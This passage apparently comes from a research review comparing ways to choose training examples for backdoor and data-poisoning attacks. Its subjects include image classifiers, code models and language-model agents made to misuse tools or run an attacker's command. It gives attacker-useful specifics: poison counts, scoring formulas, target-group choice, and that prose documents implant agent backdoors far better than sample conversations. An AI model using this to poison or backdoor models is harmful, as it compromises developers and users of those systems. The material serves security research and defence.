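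Some of the test conditions favoured DFCS. The rules that need a proxy model used a PreActResNet-18, which is similar but not identical to the victim's network. PFS used a public encoder instead of its default one. When Yang and colleagues varied the budget on CIFAR-10, they tried only 17 to 20 images, so their results are weak evidence about larger attacks. In the tests by Li, Sun and colleagues with 500 images and a patch, random selection averaged 92% to 94%, so other methods could improve on it only slightly.

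Researchers who compare selection methods usually find that their own performs best. Li, Sun and colleagues compared six rules on Tiny-ImageNet with 1,000 poisoned images. Their method, PFS, came first with an average of 91% over four triggers, followed by FUS with 89% and RD with 86%. Random selection averaged 82%. Yang and colleagues used the same dataset with 100 to 150 poisoned images and found that RD did better than FUS, and that PFS did slightly worse than random selection for the patch trigger. Li and colleagues report that FUS++, which they developed, outperforms the other selection methods.

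Attack success rates (ASRs) can differ far more between experiments than between selection rules. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* reports an ASR of under 1% with 27 random CIFAR-10 images carrying a patch, whereas Yang and colleagues report 81% with 20 random images. The patches or the training settings must account for most of this gap.

Selection may also matter more when the victim has a defence. Li, Sun and colleagues tested one that rejects inputs whose predicted label stays the same when their pixels are brightened. With a patch on Tiny-ImageNet, ASR under this defence was 33% for random selection, 41% for FUS and 45% for PFS. Without a defence, PFS led random selection by only four or five points. But the researchers say PFS does not improve significantly on FUS against defences.

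### When the proxy differs from the victim's model

FUS and RD score images with a proxy model, so the images they choose may suit the proxy better than the victim model. Two papers seem to disagree about how much this matters for FUS, even though the first paper's four authors all worked on the second.

Xia and colleagues selected images under one set of training conditions and tested them under others, varying the network, optimiser, batch size and learning rate. On CIFAR-10, FUS still beat random selection by 1 to 6 points and needed 14% to 59% less poison for the same attack success rate. They concluded that the selected images transfer well.

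Li, Sun and colleagues compared FUS with an ideal version whose proxy had exactly the same settings as the victim. The ideal version did better in almost every test, and they concluded that a mismatch between the proxy's settings and the victim's significantly weakens the attack.

Both conclusions can be true, because the first paper measured how far FUS stays above random selection, and the second measured how far it falls below its result when the proxy matches the victim. The second paper's figures also allow the first comparison. For a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, FUS beat random selection by 8.4 points when the proxy matched the victim and by 5.2 to 8.9 points in the other 17 combinations of network and image augmentation. Three of these combinations have identical figures for different networks, which looks like a copying error, but leaving them out does not change the range.

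Only the second paper varied augmentation, which means randomly cropping, flipping, rotating or recolouring images during training. In these results, changing the augmentation weakened FUS no more than changing the network did, although cropping and rotation alter the trigger as well as the picture and could plausibly change which poisoned images a network finds hard. The choice of baseline probably explains most of the disagreement.

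A mismatch between the proxy's network and the victim's can still change which rule works better. With the blended trigger, averaged over the augmentations, FUS beat PFS by 1.6 points when the victim used the proxy's network, VGG-16, but lost by 1.5 and 1.8 points on the two other networks. All of these networks are image classifiers trained from scratch on the same data. Muhamed and colleagues took sets that SAILS chose for one language model and tried them on others, and the results suggest that transfer is weaker between language models.

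### Code models

Most selection rules were developed for images, where the trigger is a change to pixels. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on models that read computer programs. Three triggers inserted code that has no effect, one renamed a function, and one replaced a number with an equivalent expression, so none changed how the programs behaved.

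The paper, from October 2026, also proposes a new score, TNCS. A high RD score may come from the program rather than the trigger, and PFS does not consider whether the trigger's effect favours the target. TNCS measures how much the trigger changes the model's support for the target:

s(x) = |log p(t | x′) − log p(t | x″)|

where x′ = the program with the trigger, x″ = the same program with the trigger neutralised, and p(t | ·) = the probability that the scoring model gives to the target label t.

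Suppose the model gives the target label a probability of 0.6 for one triggered program and 0.2 once the trigger is neutralised. The program's TNCS score is log 3, or about 1.1. For a second program, the probability is 0.1 either way, so the score is 0. TNCS would select the first program because the trigger raises the target label's probability, while RD would select the second because the model's prediction is further from the target label.

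To neutralise inserted code, the attacker replaces it with the same number of placeholder tokens; for names and numbers, the attacker uses ordinary substitutes. Comparing the triggered program directly with the original would be easier, but the inserted code shifts everything after it. In one test, that version had an ASR of 84%, compared with 94% for TNCS and 90% for random selection. Lee and colleagues also checked that the placeholders themselves were not responsible for the scores. Hiding the trigger changed the model's output 13 to 52 times more than hiding a random stretch of code of the same length.

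The search runs in rounds like FUS, but trains the scoring model for only one pass in each.

The first task was to decide whether a program contains a security flaw, and the attacker wanted flawed programs to pass as safe. With a budget of 0.1%, or 21 programs, TNCS had the highest ASR for all five triggers. The figures are means of five runs for random selection and three for the other rules:

| Trigger | No poison | Random | Best earlier rule | TNCS |
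|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted condition | 56.7% | 60.6 ± 7.0% | RD, 68.1 ± 3.9% | 70.7 ± 5.0% |
| Inserted code that varies | 55.8% | 58.3 ± 9.5% | FUS, 70.7 ± 4.0% | 73.9 ± 6.3% |
| Inserted assertion | 50.8% | 57.4 ± 7.1% | FUS++, 60.1 ± 1.0% | 61.1 ± 4.0% |
| Renamed function | 63.4% | 89.2 ± 3.8% | RD, 90.2 ± 4.7% | 92.8 ± 2.4% |
| Rewritten number | 58.1% | 53.8 ± 5.7% | FUS, 58.4 ± 1.3% | 61.3 ± 4.5% |

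The unpoisoned model already classified more than half of the flawed programs as safe (first column), and with the rewritten number as the trigger, TNCS raised that share by only about three points. Its lead over the best earlier rule was at most 3.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. TNCS came first in all five comparisons, which is better evidence than any single lead. At three times the budget, however, it was best for only two triggers, and for the inserted assertion it reached 72%, compared with 84% for random selection.

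The differences were much larger in the second task, where the model decides whether two programs do the same thing. An unpoisoned model gave the attacker's answer about 8% of the time. RD stayed near that level for two triggers at every budget. PFS reached 99% to 100% with all three kinds of inserted code, often beating TNCS, but stayed near 8% when the trigger was a rewritten number. With that trigger and the smallest budget, TNCS reached 87% and random selection reached 39%.

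Lee and colleagues conclude that each published score collapsed on at least one kind of trigger. Their results support this only for RD and PFS, because FUS and FUS++ would have taken too long to run on this task. Random selection beat both RD and PFS on the rewritten number, so an unsuitable rule can do worse than choosing at random.

They explain RD's result by arguing that it picks pairs of programs that the model confidently classifies as equivalent, and that this evidence of equivalence outweighs the trigger. For PFS, they argue that changing one number barely affects the features, so every candidate gets nearly the same score. This explanation seems incomplete, because an uninformative ranking should do about as well as random selection, and PFS does much worse. Perhaps PFS ranks long programs highest, and changing one number in a long program has very little effect.

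Forgetting counts had a different problem, in that they gave FUS almost nothing to rank programs by. Developers fine-tune these models for only three to five passes, so the models have little time to forget any program. No program was forgotten three times, and at most 4.8% were forgotten twice, far fewer than in the original image experiments. FUS still took 4.3 hours, while TNCS and RD each took 56 minutes. An attacker or tester could check the distribution of forgetting counts before running such a search.

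TNCS also works for models that write code, using the average log-probability of the tokens in the attacker's chosen output. In a program-repair task with 93 poisoned examples, it raised the ASR from 58% to 85% for the inserted condition and from 51% to 88% for the renamed function. Lee and colleagues compared it only with random selection because none of the earlier rules they considered applies to generated text.

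Avoiding poor examples may matter more than finding the best ones. On the first task, with the rewritten number and a 0.5% budget, TNCS had an ASR of 87% and random selection had 85%. Keeping the lowest-scoring examples instead reduced the ASR to 61%, barely above that of the unpoisoned model.

The chosen examples transferred fairly well. When the attacker scored them with one of two code models and the victim trained the other, the attack success rate fell by at most 3 points. RD's success rate fell by about 4 points, to the level of random selection, when the proxy's learning rate and batch size differed from the victim's. Both code models are small by current standards, and Lee and colleagues did not test defences.

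### Some targets take less poison

The attacker also has to choose a target class. When Yang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 patch test with each class as the target, DFCS had an ASR of 95% to 99% for nine classes and about 89% for the tenth, frogs. RD fell to about 70% for frogs, and random selection fell to about 45%. Random selection had reached 81% with the original target, aeroplanes, so changing the target class made a bigger difference than most changes of selection rule.

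*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive online article, measures how much poisoned data it takes to make a model misclassify one group of people or data points. The attacked model is a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. The attacker first constructs a target model that misclassifies the whole group while fitting the remaining data as well as possible. The attacker then adds poisoned points one at a time, moving the attacked model towards the target, until the attacked model misclassifies at least half of the group.

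The article applies this to US census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Among people who earn less, flipping the predictions took 1,490 poisoned points for those who had never married, but only 281 for divorced people in craft and repair jobs. The clean model had classified both groups perfectly, so its accuracy on a group does not show how easy the group is to attack.

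Experiments with two-dimensional data suggest that a group at the edge of its class is easy to attack because the boundary can move past it without affecting many other points. A group in the middle is surrounded by similar points that the model would also have to get wrong, and attacking one such group took more than 800 poisoned points. The size of the group had no clear effect on difficulty. The best predictor was how much worse the target model fitted the clean data than the original model did. This agrees with the reachability threshold of Lu and colleagues, which is higher when the clean data push the parameters away from the target model more strongly.

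Attacking one of the two census groups takes five times as much poison as attacking the other, whereas FUS at best roughly halved the poison that Xia and colleagues needed. A linear model and a backdoored image classifier are too different for an exact comparison, but an attacker who can choose the target may gain more from doing so than from choosing which examples to poison. Someone testing a model should therefore try several groups, including those at the edge of a class, because an average could hide the groups that are easiest to attack.

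### Poison count and model size

Results from Souly and colleagues suggest that about 250 documents are enough to backdoor a language model of any size. If so, an attacker might have little reason to choose examples carefully. Work from 2026 supports the idea that the number of documents matters, but shows that the number required depends heavily on the behaviour being implanted.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to plant a backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the poisoned share of the data did not predict it.

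Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a backdoor that makes an agent run the attacker's command. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. In a single run with a rare string as the trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents led a 4-billion-parameter model to run the command at least once in 32 attempts on just 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues succeeded with a tenth as many documents, but their backdoor only produced gibberish and did not have to survive this later training.

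Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to poison. They compared three models trained on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. With a type of file path as the trigger, the attack success rate over 32 attempts was 13% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents and the same amount of clean text, so neither can explain the increase.

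*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for a different kind of poison, which makes a model favour one named entity over another without any trigger. After instruction tuning on clean data, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This may be because an untriggered preference affects ordinary answers, so clean training can correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive during that training. The models were also mostly smaller than those of Hu and colleagues.

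For general damage, the share of poisoned text remains a natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a varying poisoned share ε and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was approximately

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Both were larger for larger models. In a simple smooth model, a would be 2, because the parameters move in proportion to ε and the loss is flat at its minimum. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful information.

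None of these experiments tested whether well-chosen examples could lower the number required. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, small poisoned sets remain a threat to large models, and selection has helped most with small sets in image experiments. Selection is probably of little use to an attacker who can easily write 500 documents when 250 are enough. It is more likely to help when examples are difficult or expensive to produce, or when the behaviour is hard to train into the model.

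The content of the poisoned documents can matter at a fixed budget. Hu and colleagues compared documents that describe the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose with documents that show an agent following it in sample conversations. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93% for the prose and 3% for the conversations.
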